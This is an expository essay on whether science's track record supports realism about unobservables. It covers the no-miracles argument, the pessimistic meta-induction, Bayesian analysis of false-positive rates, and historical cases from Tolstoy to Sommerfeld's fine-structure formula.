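# Can the track record of science confirm claims about unobservables? The pessimistic meta-induction and its Bayesian form

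## What the question asks and the probability it needs

According to the atomic theory of matter, every solid, liquid and gas consists of very small particles in constant motion. Some of the theory's consequences are observable. For example, air in a sealed bottle pushes harder on the glass as it warms, and hydrogen and oxygen combine into water in a fixed proportion by weight. Other consequences concern the particles themselves, such as how heavy they are, how fast they move and how many fill a glass of water. Nobody can see an atom with the naked eye. People believe in atoms because the theory has worked very well, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century over whether that is a good enough reason.

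The same doubt extends to electrons, fields and curved spacetime. Realists take the success of our best theories as strong evidence that those theories are close to the truth about such things, though some realists apply this only to the parts of a theory that produced its success. Pessimists point to the many successful theories that scientists later rejected. Some Bayesians (philosophers who measure belief by probabilities) think that success cannot establish a theory's truth if the theory's starting probability is very low or unknown, or if a false theory would have been just as likely to succeed.

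### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines "observable" in this debate as what a person can perceive with unaided senses under favourable conditions, so a planet is observable and a proton is not. Scientists usually use the word more broadly, for whatever their instruments can detect. Philosophers have criticised the line between observable and unobservable as blurry, but this mainly troubles people who want to believe claims about observables and not claims about unobservables. It matters less to realists, who believe claims of both kinds.

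Scientific realism is the view that our best-tested theories are approximately true, including in what they imply about unobservables. Realists hold that the world science investigates exists independently of our minds, that sentences about electrons are literally true or false, just as sentences about chairs are, and that scientific inquiry lets us know which of these sentences are true. Instrumentalists, who treat talk of electrons as a device for predicting meter readings, reject the second claim. The dispute over science's track record is almost entirely about the third.

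Realists say "approximately" because hardly any of them think current theories are exactly right. A theory is approximately true if it is strictly false but close enough to the truth in the relevant respects, though philosophers still dispute how to define that closeness. Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended atoms when many other physicists would not, thought atomic theory was largely correct even though he knew it had trouble accounting for specific heats (the energy needed to warm a substance by one degree). He also knew, as Psillos points out in *Tolstoy's argument*, that molecules must have some inner structure that nobody had yet described.

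Empirical adequacy is a weaker condition than truth. An empirically adequate theory is right about everything observable, past and future, whether or not its claims about unobservables are true. If matter were continuous but behaved in every observable respect as if it were made of atoms, atomic theory would be empirically adequate but false. Much of the difficulty in confirming claims about unobservables is that a true theory and a merely adequate one will both pass every test with an observable result.

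Realists put most weight on novel predictions, which are correct predictions of something that nobody used in building the theory. A theory adjusted to fit known facts deserves less credit for fitting them. General relativity entails that a massive body such as the Sun bends light passing near it, and Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed this bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919.

Evidence about a theory can also be of two sorts. First-order evidence is about the theory's own subject matter, as spectra are for quantum theory. Second-order evidence is about how reliable scientists, their methods or successful theories in general have been. A patient who wonders about a diagnosis can look at the X-ray, which is first-order evidence, or ask how often the doctor's diagnoses have turned out to be right, which is second-order evidence. The track record of science is second-order evidence,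 and it is not obvious how much it should count for someone who already has the first-order evidence.

### Paris in the 1890s

People argued from the track record of science well before philosophers gave the argument its present form. In August 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy published an essay in French, "The Non-Acting", in which he complained that every year brings discoveries that astonish the world and that their own promoters later admit to be mistakes. He saw no right to suppose that his century was an exception, so he concluded that some of what then passed for science would look to later generations as medieval scholasticism looked to his own. Psillos stresses how modest this conclusion is. Tolstoy claimed only that some theories of his day would fall, not that all or most would, or that any particular one probably would. That claim is much weaker, and so harder to dismiss, than the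 modern pessimistic meta-induction, which holds that current successful theories are probably false because many past ones were.

Tolstoy was contributing to a public quarrel over the "bankruptcy of science". Its best-known figure was Ferdinand Brunetière, a literary critic and editor of the *Revue des Deux Mondes*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Brunetière wondered in 1889 whether natural selection might one day be forgotten like Descartes's vortices. But his famous 1895 article, "Après une visite au Vatican", which he reprinted in *Questions actuelles* (1907), is far more about broken promises than about discarded theories. Science had promised to tell us where we come from, how to live and what becomes of us, and in his view it had not delivered. He treats "bankruptcy" as a phrase already in use, partly concedes that it is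 a noisy metaphor, and claims only "partial" failures. The Spectator described the charge in the same way when it summarised the article for English readers on 26 January 1895.

Several eminent scientists answered by claiming less for science. Charles Richet, a physiologist, replied that science attends only to phenomena and had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things. The chemist Marcelin Berthelot, who did not believe in atoms, argued much the same in 1897. Richet also gave a historical example of unwarranted pessimism. In 1823 two investigators had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin and were studying it. The example is a fair objection to the view that past failure proves future failure. However, if science describes only phenomena, as the main defence held, then the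 failure of old theories about hidden causes does not count against it, but it cannot establish that atoms exist either.

The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré tried to limit that loss. In a passage from his 1900 address to the International Congress of Physics in Paris, which he reused two years later in *Science and Hypothesis*, he wrote that the man of the world sees "ruins piled upon ruins" and decides that theories are entirely in vain. Poincaré called this scepticism superficial. Augustin Fresnel, for example, had explained light as a movement in the ether, an invisible medium filling space. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later replaced that explanation, and physicists came to interpret light quite differently, yet Fresnel's equations still gave the right results. Poincaré inferred that the equations express real relations between things, and that these relations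 are what lasts. He thought the names we give to those things, once "motion" and later "electric current", are only images that we put in place of objects we can never reach. He also thought it rash to promise that belief in electrons, then the newest particles, would never go into eclipse.

Boltzmann agreed that we should look for what survives a change of theory, but he saw no reason why only equations should survive. He argued that if history makes every hypothesis insecure, it makes the equations insecure too, and that physicists had in any case reached those equations by assuming a very large number of separate particles.

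Physicists took about a decade to settle whether atoms exist, and did so without counting past theories. Albert Einstein worked out how the impacts of molecules should move a tiny grain suspended in a liquid, which is known as Brownian motion, and the French physicist Jean Perrin made the measurements. Perrin's figures for the weights and sizes of molecules were precise and agreed with one another. One after another, former doubters accepted that atoms exist, including Poincaré shortly before his death. Boltzmann did not see this, because he had taken his own life in 1906. In 1913 the philosopher André Lalande wrote that an old philosophical question had received a positive answer.

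Perrin's case is the standard example of first-order evidence for something unobservable. The philosopher Peter Achinstein has argued from it that a compelling case for realism about an entity requires first-order evidence about that particular entity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the triumph of atomism also ended the historical pessimism of the period. That may well be right about what people came to think, but the success of atomism does not refute Tolstoy, because he had said only that some theories would fall, which is consistent with one theory being vindicated. The argument came back in the later twentieth century, when Hilary Putnam wrote that science's success would be a miracle on any view except realism, and Larry Laudan replied with examples of successful theories that scientists had since abandoned.

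### Bayes's theorem and the disease test

The question is how much a theory's success should change our confidence that it is true. Most of the recent literature puts this in terms of probability. Belief comes in degrees between 0 and 1, and evidence changes the degree. The probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E is its prior, P(H). Its probability after the evidence is its posterior, P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E". The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E | H), is called the likelihood. This name is unfortunate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes, because it suggests the probability of the hypothesis itself.

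By definition P(H | E) is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. The probability of both together equals P(H) × P(E | H). The evidence can turn up in two ways, with H true or with H false, so the probability of E is the sum of the two. That gives the theorem in its ordinary form:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

It is often easier to work with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

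P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its denial does. The evidence changes the odds on the hypothesis only through this ratio.

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and that a test for it never misses a case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has about a 2% chance of being ill. In a group of 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy, so only one of about 51 positive results is correct. In the odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 20 (1 divided by 0.05) gives odds of about 1 to 50, which is the same answer.

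Most people get this wrong, including physicians. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reviews an experiment in which physicians answered a version of the question. Only 18% gave the correct answer, 2%, and 45% said 95%. (In another experiment, which stated the problem in head-counts as above, 72% of participants got it right.) The physicians who said 95% had apparently ignored how rare the disease is. Their answer would have been correct if half the people tested had been ill. If 1 in 10 had been ill, the correct answer would have been 69%, and if 1 in 100, about 17%.

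"Confirm" can mean to raise the probability of a hypothesis or to make it probable, and many arguments about science switch between the two meanings. The positive result confirms the illness in the first sense, because it raises the probability almost twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, but not in the second, because the patient is still very probably healthy. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1 and the prior is neither 0 nor 1. Whether the hypothesis ends up probable depends on how large the likelihood ratio and the prior are. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

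Now let T stand for "this theory is approximately true" and S for "this theory is predictively successful". Truth takes the place of the illness, a little oddly, and success the place of the positive result. The share of true theories in the population from which the theory comes is the base rate of truth, and it corresponds to the 1 in 1,000. The 5% becomes k, the false-positive rate, which is P(S | not-T), the probability that a theory succeeds although it is not approximately true. So:

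P(T | S) = P(T) × P(S | T) / [P(T) × P(S | T) + P(not-T) × k]

If approximately true theories always succeeded, a successful theory would be more likely true than false only if k were smaller than the prior odds of truth. If 1 theory in 100 is true, k has to be below 1 in 99, and if 1 in 1,000 is true, it has to be below 1 in 999. A realist who says that false theories rarely succeed therefore has to say how rarely and compare that rate with the prior odds of truth.

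The analogy with disease testing is inexact in places. The test never missed a case, but approximately true theories do make wrong predictions, as the atomic theory did about specific heats, so P(S | T) is less than 1. A health service can also find out how common a disease is by examining people, whereas nobody has a list of which theories are true. Roush (2012) writes in *Pessimistic Induction* that it seems impossible to judge the probabilities involved accurately. A prior also need not be a base rate. The two coincide for a patient picked at random, but the prior for a theory that physicists have worked on for decades may be someone's considered degree of belief. Bayesians disagree about what makes such a prior reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, some allow any coherent prior, while others also require it to be free from bias.

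The question also told the physicians to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms or signs. This condition is why the base rate affects the answer so strongly. A doctor who had examined the patient would start from a different prior. Similarly, by 1913 Lalande knew much more about atoms than that they belonged to a successful theory, because he had Perrin's measurements.

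## The realist case: success would be unlikely if theories were false

The main argument for realism is that our best theories predict too well to be badly wrong. Philosophers call it the no-miracles argument, after a remark by Putnam, but J. J. C. Smart had given a version of it in 1963. Physicists explain the behaviour of galvanometers and cloud chambers, which detect electric currents and charged particles, by supposing that there are electrons. Smart argued that the instruments behave as we should expect if electrons exist, and that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" for so many instruments to behave this way if electrons did not exist. Lyons (2025) explains in *Scientific Realism* that Smart's argument uses unobservables to explain facts about the natural world, whereas other realists try to explain why theories succeed.

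In a passage that Norton (2026) quotes in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, Putnam says that if there is no curved spacetime, it is a miracle that a theory about it predicts correctly. He adds that the laws of the older theory of gravity follow from those of the newer one as a limiting case, and that the significance of this fact would be unexplained if the objects of both theories were fictions.

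In 1973 Richard Boyd stated the realist's conclusion as a claim about evidence. He wrote that the usual reasons for accepting a theory are ordinarily evidence that it is at least approximately true, including its account of what causes what. On this view, a physicist who accepts the evidence for electrons has no good reason to believe only the theory's predictions about meter readings.

### One theory or the whole of science

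Putnam and Boyd applied the argument to mature science as a whole. They treated realism as a very general hypothesis, that accepted theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and the success of science as the evidence for it. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, finds this version unattractive because the sciences differ too much. Nothing he knows of in sociology or dietetics makes him think that their theories have identified a hidden structure of the world. He also denies that anyone can test the hypothesis, because it implies that the next theory physicists accept for its predictions will be approximately true, and physicists can check only the predictions.

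In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold uses a similar complaint to argue that Putnam and Boyd are inconsistent. Scientists do not accept explanations that predict nothing new and unify nothing, and realism about science as a whole is such an explanation. Putnam and Boyd held that philosophers should use only the methods scientists use, so they should reject it too.

The alternative is to make the argument for one theory at a time. There is one argument for Fresnel's theory of light and another for general relativity, and for Worrall any general realism is just the sum of such arguments. *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism* (Vickers 2016) describes a gradual move in the literature towards this local version. The local version covers fewer theories but is easier to defend, because a realist can say exactly which success would be surprising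 if the theory were false.

### Why novel predictions count for more

Worrall's main example is the prediction from Fresnel's theory that if a small opaque disc stands in light from a point source, the centre of its shadow will be as bright as if the disc were not there. Fresnel had not noticed this implication. Siméon Poisson derived it, and most of Fresnel's colleagues thought it showed that the theory was absurd. François Arago then did the experiment and found the bright spot.

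In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth. The theory correctly entails that planets sometimes appear to go backwards. But astronomers chose the sizes and speeds of the circles to fit the backward motions they had observed, so the theory was bound to get those motions right whether or not the planets really move that way.

Musgrave illustrates the point with arithmetic in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*. A scientist guesses that a quantity P depends linearly on another quantity Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, and concludes that P = 7Q + 3. The formula was certain to fit these measurements whether or not it is true, because she used them to derive it. In Bayes's theorem, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the formula is true do not change. If she then sets Q to 5 and finds that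 P is 38, she has new evidence for the formula. A fact known before the theory can also count as a novel prediction if nobody used it to build the theory.

A prediction also has to be risky. Vickers gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who correctly predicted that the surface of Venus would be hot. No realist wants to call his fanciful theory approximately true. But "hot" covers a huge range of temperatures, and a false theory could easily get that much right.

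### The electron's magnetic moment

The most precise test of any physical theory so far concerns quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of light and electrically charged particles. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and physicists express the magnet's strength as a number, g/2. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron makes it exactly 1. QED adds a correction, because the electron interacts with particles that appear for extremely short times in otherwise empty space:

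g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + C₈(α/π)⁴ + C₁₀(α/π)⁵ + ...

Here α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. C₂ is 1/2, so the first correction alone brings the prediction to about 1.00116. Later corrections are much harder to calculate. C₁₀, for example, involves 12,672 diagrams, each representing an integral. The full prediction also includes small contributions from other particles and forces.

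Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, held a single electron in a magnetic field at less than a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. Their result was 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, or 0.13 parts in a trillion. They worked blind, so that neither the prediction nor earlier measurements could influence them. Their value was still the most precise when Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025) reviewed the field in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*. Theory and measurement agree to about 1 part in a trillion, which is like predicting the distance to the Moon with an error of less than half a millimetre.

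The test could be ten times stricter if physicists knew α better. They determine α by measuring how atoms recoil from light, and the two best measurements, one with caesium and one with rubidium, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. The two values of α give slightly different predictions, so physicists can claim that prediction and measurement agree only to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. The disagreement was still unresolved in August 2026, when the *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) listed it among the problems for the new experiment to address.

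The electron's magnetism tests QED only because physicists can get α another way, from recoiling atoms. Fan and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards, assuming QED and working out α from their measurement of the electron's magnetism. Putting that value back into the formula would guarantee perfect agreement, so the agreement would be no evidence for QED.

The realist claims that QED could hardly predict so well without being approximately true. Worrall does not think anyone should believe QED is exactly true, and he mentions doubts about whether physicists can yet state it in a fully coherent form.

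### The argument in two probabilities

In probability terms, the realist has two premises. The first is that an approximately true theory will probably succeed, so P(S | T) is high. The second is that a theory that is not even approximately true will probably fail, so P(S | not-T), the false-positive rate k, is low. Suppose the values are 0.95 and 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so success multiplies the odds on truth by 19. Even prior odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A lower prior gives a lower posterior probability, and the premises do not include a prior, which is why some critics say the argument ignores the base rate.

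If T meant strict truth, a high P(S | T) would be easy to defend, because everything that follows from a true theory is true. But realists claim only approximate truth, and Worrall points out that nobody has shown that the consequences of an approximately true theory must be approximately true. This matters for a prediction to twelve decimal places, because a theory could be close to the truth in most respects and still get the tenth digit wrong.

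The claim that P(S | not-T) is low is more controversial. Harold Jeffreys showed how easy it is to construct false theories that succeed. Suppose a theory's equation, y = f(x), gives the right value at x₀. Then y = f(x) + (x − x₀)h(x) gives the same value at x₀ for any function h, but can give very different values elsewhere. There are infinitely many such rivals. Since P(S | not-T) is an average over all the false theories, weighted by how probable each one is, it can be low only if these rivals together have very little probability.

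Worrall thinks it reasonable to dismiss them because they are put together to fit the result and lack the unity of a theory like Fresnel's. He admits, though, that nobody has defined unity in general or shown that unified theories are more likely to be true. He concludes that the argument rests on an intuition that is strong enough to make realism the default position but cannot be turned into a proof. In *The no miracles intuition and the no miracles argument* (2011), he adds that a more ambitious version was bound to fail. If he is right, the 0.05 is a judgement of plausibility. Some realists, however, have tried to support a low figure by looking at how often theories succeed.

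### Does selection explain the success?

Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims at empirical adequacy rather than truth, argued in 1980 that the success of science is no miracle. Mice run from cats, he argued, because species that could not cope with their enemies have died out. Similarly, theories face fierce competition and scientists drop the ones that fail, so it is no surprise that current theories are successful.

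Worrall answers with a comparison he takes from Peter Lipton. If a club admits only people with red hair, that rule explains why all the members have red hair. It does not explain why a particular member, Ginger, has red hair, which depends on Ginger's genes. Similarly, selection explains why scientists accept successful theories, but not how a theory about unobservable things came to predict correctly.

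QED is a good test of this reply. According to Gabrielse and Venanzoni, the best measurements of the electron's magnetism between 1947 and 1954, when the theory was new, were uncertain by about 4 parts in 100,000. Physicists choosing between theories at that time could use only those first few digits. The theory has since matched measurements tens of millions of times more precise, which profoundly surprised Freeman Dyson, one of its inventors. Selection could explain this if physicists had started with an enormous number of rival theories and kept the lucky one, but they didn't.

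Norton also objects that if being right about hidden causes makes a theory even slightly more likely to survive, then survival is some evidence of truth, and nothing in van Fraassen's argument rules this out.

A follower of van Fraassen could say instead that the surviving theories succeed because they are empirically adequate. Musgrave objects that this is circular, because calling a theory empirically adequate only means that its observable predictions are correct, which is the fact we wanted to explain. Similarly, rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it had rained" does not. He concedes that no evidence could favour a theory's truth over its mere empirical adequacy, since the same observations would follow from both, but he prefers truth because it explains more.

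### The charge of circularity

In 1986 Arthur Fine attacked the no-miracles argument, which is an inference to the best explanation. On this argument, a successful theory is probably true because its truth best explains its success. Antirealists doubt that inferences of this kind lead to the truth about unobservables. Fine said that a realist who uses one to defend realism assumes what is in dispute, that good explanations "carry truth as well as explanatory efficacy".

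Realists can reply that their opponents reason in the same way about things they can see. Worrall takes an example from Poincaré. Kepler found that all the positions Tycho Brahe had recorded for a planet lay on an ellipse. He concluded that the planet moved along the ellipse, not that Brahe had happened to look only when the planet was crossing it. Antirealists accept Kepler's conclusion, so they cannot reject such reasoning altogether. They can still accept it for the unseen positions of a visible planet and reject it for electrons. The example shows that they need a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it leaves open whether they have one.

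Musgrave instead defends a weaker conclusion. He starts from the principle that it is reasonable to believe, tentatively, that the best available explanation of any fact is true. Given that principle, the argument is deductively valid. The principle also allows for mistakes. Someone who hears scratching in the wall at night and finds the cheese gone can reasonably believe there is a mouse, even if there turns out not to be one. Musgrave states clearly what realists assume, but Fine's objection applies to his principle. The probabilistic version leaves out the word "explanation" but faces the same objection, because a realist still needs some reason to think that few false theories succeed, and cannot count the false theories that succeed without first knowing which theories are false.

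### Norton's case for particular theories

Norton partly agrees with Fine's side, because people count so many different things as explanations that explaining well cannot be a reliable sign of truth. For example, forecasters explain complicated weather changes in terms of a "cold front", a concept that is useful partly because it leaves out or falsifies much of the detail. He concludes that the no-miracles argument fails as a general argument for realism, because its notion of success is too broad and its notion of explanation too vague.

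He does not conclude that the evidence for particular theories is weak. When he examined standard examples of inference to the best explanation in science, he found that they worked without any special notion of explanation. Scientists had compared a theory that fitted the evidence with a rival that either conflicted with the evidence or needed more and more unsupported assumptions. He argues that Darwin's case for natural selection can be restated in this way.

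In *Small-r realism* (2026), Norton reduces realism as a general principle to the view that experience can support claims about the world very strongly, though never with certainty. How strongly it supports a given science, he thinks, depends on the evidence in that science. He agrees with the philosopher Carl Hoefer that modern chemistry is ready for a realist reading but present quantum theory is not. He therefore disagrees with realists who rely on predictive success, whose most precise example comes from quantum theory. On his approach, a prediction correct to twelve digits is not enough for a realist reading if physicists cannot yet say what the theory implies about the world.

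Worrall doubts that arguments for particular theories can do without the no-miracles intuition. The rival theory, that light is a stream of particles, implied that there would be no bright spot, so Arago's experiment counted heavily against it. But evidence against the only known rival did not establish Fresnel's theory, because a theory that nobody had thought of might also have predicted the spot. Worrall thinks we can set that possibility aside only by judging that such a success would be too great a coincidence if Fresnel had been badly wrong. Norton accepts that there may be better theories that nobody has thought of. He thinks this makes the support for present theories fallible but gives no reason to infer that they are mistaken.

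## The pessimist case: successful theories have been discarded before

Pessimists agree that our best theories predict very well. They deny that this is a good sign of truth, because earlier theories also predicted well and scientists now think many of those theories were badly wrong. Four philosophers gave the argument its modern form between 1976 and 1981. Two of them, Putnam and William Newton-Smith, were defending realism at the time and stated the argument to answer it.

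### From Hesse to Newton-Smith

In 1976, Mary Hesse started from what she called the principle of no privilege, that our own theories are as open to radical change as past theories were. In reasoning quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that every major theory includes an account of what the world is made of, and that these accounts have changed more than anything else in science. Because the accounts conflict, they cannot all be true, and Hesse concluded that all of them, including ours, must be false.

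The step from "not all true" to "all false" depends on the principle. If five witnesses give five different times for a robbery, one of them may still be right. Hesse needed the principle to rule out the claim that our own theory is the correct one, and she admitted that she got it by induction from the history of science. A realist who thinks that present theories have much better evidence than past ones had can therefore reject it. The argument also requires that the theories really conflict. When two theories disagree about the details of the same thing, the later one may only be a correction of the earlier one.

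Putnam described a similar argument in 1978 as a disaster that realists had to prevent. A term refers if it picks out something that exists. "Oxygen" refers, but "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not. Suppose no term for an unobservable in the science of fifty years ago referred. Then by a "meta-induction", an induction about theories instead of about nature, the terms scientists use today probably do not refer either.

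Putnam tried to block this with a theory of reference that he and Saul Kripke had developed. On this theory, "electricity" refers to whatever causes sparks, shocks and similar effects, even if people who use the word have false beliefs about it. Niels Bohr was wrong about how electrons move, but he was still talking about electrons. Putnam conceded that "phlogiston" and "ether" do not refer.

In 1981, Newton-Smith accepted that the record supported a "pessimistic induction" that scientists will find any theory false within, say, 200 years. He remained a realist because he thought science could still be getting nearer to the truth. His evidence was that newer theories predict better than older ones, which he thought would be a mystery if the newer ones did not also contain more truth.

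### Laudan's list

Putnam and Boyd treated realism as a hypothesis about science, so Laudan tested it against history in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He assumed that a theory can be approximately true only if its central terms refer. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no theory of genes could be close to the truth, however accurate its predictions. He then listed twelve theories that had been successful even though, we now believe, some of their central terms referred to nothing.

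Laudan's list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, a geology built around Noah's flood, and phlogiston. It also includes the effluvial theory of static electricity, vital forces in physiology, circular inertia, spontaneous generation, two theories of heat (as a fluid called caloric and as a vibration), and two kinds of ether. Laudan wrote that he could extend the list "ad nauseam".

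He also gave examples of theories about real things that did badly for a long time. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up atomic theory because it worked so poorly, and Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years. These cases are only weak evidence against the realist's other premise, that an approximately true theory will probably succeed, because a theory can be about real things and still describe them badly.

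Laudan's best-known claim is that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms refer, one could find "half a dozen" once successful theories whose terms mostly do not. If that were right, at most one in seven successful past theories, or about 14%, was approximately true. But the ratio was a guess, which Laudan introduced with the words "I daresay" and did not support with a count. Earlier in the paper he had said that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not carry out there. His twelve examples do not support the ratio either, because calculating it also requires counting the successful theories whose terms do refer.

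Putnam had made his claim only for mature sciences, and humoral medicine was hardly one. Laudan replied that the ether theories belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, and that Putnam counted physics as mature if any science is. He added that some realists define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as special cases. On that definition, the claim that mature sciences preserve their theories is true whatever the historical record.

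Other realists tried to show that the old terms referred to something real. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that "ether" might have referred to the electromagnetic field all along. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) that this defense gives up what realists care about. If a term can refer even though the theory around it was radically mistaken, then our own terms may refer while our theories are just as mistaken. Realists wanted to show that we can trust current theories' descriptions of electrons, and this defense shows at most that electrons exist in some form.

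### Three readings of the argument

Philosophers still disagree about what Laudan was trying to prove. On the most familiar reading, he argued by induction that because most successful theories of the past were false, our successful theories are probably false too. *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?* (Vecsey 2024) quotes a very similar argument from Laudan's 1977 book. The induction is not among the eight conclusions at the end of his 1981 paper, where he also denied that he had refuted every possible form of realism.

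The induction needs a large and fairly chosen set of past theories that resemble ours in relevant ways. Stanford points out that it also needs a reason for calling the past theories false that does not depend on current science. We say that there is no phlogiston largely because we believe modern chemistry. Someone who concludes that modern chemistry is probably false can no longer use it to show that the phlogiston theory was false. This is less of a problem where experiments refuted the old theory directly.

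A second reading avoids the problem by treating the argument as a reductio, which starts from the opponent's view and shows that it undermines itself. Psillos set it out in this form in 1996. Suppose that current successful theories are approximately true. Then past theories that posited quite different things were not approximately true, even though they were also successful. So success is not a reliable sign of truth, and we lose our reason for supposing that current theories are approximately true. They may still be true on this reading, but their success does not entitle us to believe that they are.

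Stanford notes that the point holds whichever theory, if any, is true. If several successful theories of the same subject contradict one another, at most one of them is true, so anyone who inferred truth from success was wrong about the rest. This troubles realists only if the old theories had the kind of success that realists count as evidence and the contradictions are deep. A realist can say that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both close to the truth even though they contradict each other, but nobody can say that about a theory that posits phlogiston and one that denies it exists.

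Finally, some philosophers treat the past theories simply as counterexamples. If realists claimed that all successful theories are approximately true, one successful theory that was not approximately true would refute them. Lyons has defended an argument of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument then doesn't really depend on history, because a single counterexample from any period would be enough. Seungbae Park replies to Lyons that realism was never a claim about all successful theories.

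We can instead take realists to claim that k, the false-positive rate, is low. One counterexample is compatible with that, though many may suggest that k is higher than realists think. But we cannot estimate k from a list of successful false theories without also estimating how many false theories there were altogether. If 20 of 100 false theories succeeded, k is 0.2. If 20 of 10,000 did, it is 0.002. With the realist's earlier figure of 0.95 for P(S | T), success multiplies the odds on truth by 4.75 in the first case and by 475 in the second.

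### Better lists

Laudan had set a low standard for success. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a range of things and made some correct predictions. Realists responded by requiring novel predictions. Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013) notes that this requirement made most of Laudan's twelve cases irrelevant, though philosophers still argue about phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether.

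Pessimists now needed false theories that had met the higher standard. Lyons published a list of thirteen candidates in 2002, and Vickers published a list of twenty in 2013 that included several of Lyons's. For example, Joseph Priestley used the phlogiston theory to predict that heating a calx (in modern terms, a metal oxide) in "inflammable air", or hydrogen, would turn it into a metal, and when he tried it, it did. Johannes Kepler correctly predicted that the Sun rotates in the same direction as the planets orbit, but he derived this from false ideas about a force by which the Sun moves the planets.

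Some of the cases are weaker than they look. In 1764 Johann Titius proposed that the distances of the planets from the Sun follow the rule 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, in units that make the Earth's distance 10. For n = 6 the rule gives 196. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was about 192, so the prediction was 2% out. However, the rule gives 388 for the next planet, Neptune, whose distance is about 301. The rule therefore shows that a novel prediction can come out right by luck, but it makes no false claim about anything unobservable, because it describes only distances between visible bodies.

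Vickers does not think that such a list refutes realism on its own. Some novel predictions, such as Velikovsky's about Venus, are too vague to be impressive. And many realists now say that only the parts of a theory that produced the prediction have to be true. So someone has to work out, case by case, how each false theory predicted correctly. Two of the cases that philosophers and physicists have studied most closely in this way are about electrons, Smart's own example.

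### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. In 1913 Bohr explained these lines by supposing that the atom's single electron travels round the nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, .... The atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower orbit, and the light's frequency depends on the difference in energy between the two orbits. But Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found in 1887 that what looks like a single line can be several lines very close together. Bohr's theory could not explain this fine structure, because it gave only one energy for each n.

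Arnold Sommerfeld made two changes in 1916. He allowed the orbits to be ellipses and used a second whole number, s, for their shape. If s equals n the orbit is a circle, and if s is smaller the orbit is a longer, thinner ellipse. By itself this did not split the lines, because in Newton's mechanics the energy depends on the length of the ellipse and not on how thin it is. Sommerfeld then brought in special relativity, according to which the electron's mass increases with its speed. An electron on a thin ellipse moves very fast when it is near the nucleus, and so its energy differs slightly from that of an electron on a circle with the same n. Leaving out some much smaller terms, he found that the energy is

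E(n, s) = −(RhcZ²/n²) × [1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/s − 3/4)]

Here R, h and c are constants of nature, Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen) and α is the fine-structure constant. The part before the square brackets is Bohr's energy. When n is 2, s can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by a fraction α²/4, about 1 part in 75,000.

Physicists no longer believe that electrons travel along ellipses or any other definite path. They explain the fine structure by the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld's theory did not contain. Yet Dirac's relativistic quantum theory of 1928 gives exactly the same formula as Sommerfeld's. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, reports that philosophers widely regard this case as the most serious historical challenge to realism.

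The formula agreed with experiment less well than some books suggest. It gives the energies but not which drops between them occur. Physicists tried six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, with different rules for this, and none fitted all the observations. But leading physicists thought the successes far outweighed these problems, and Vickers argues that realists today should not use hindsight to overrule them.

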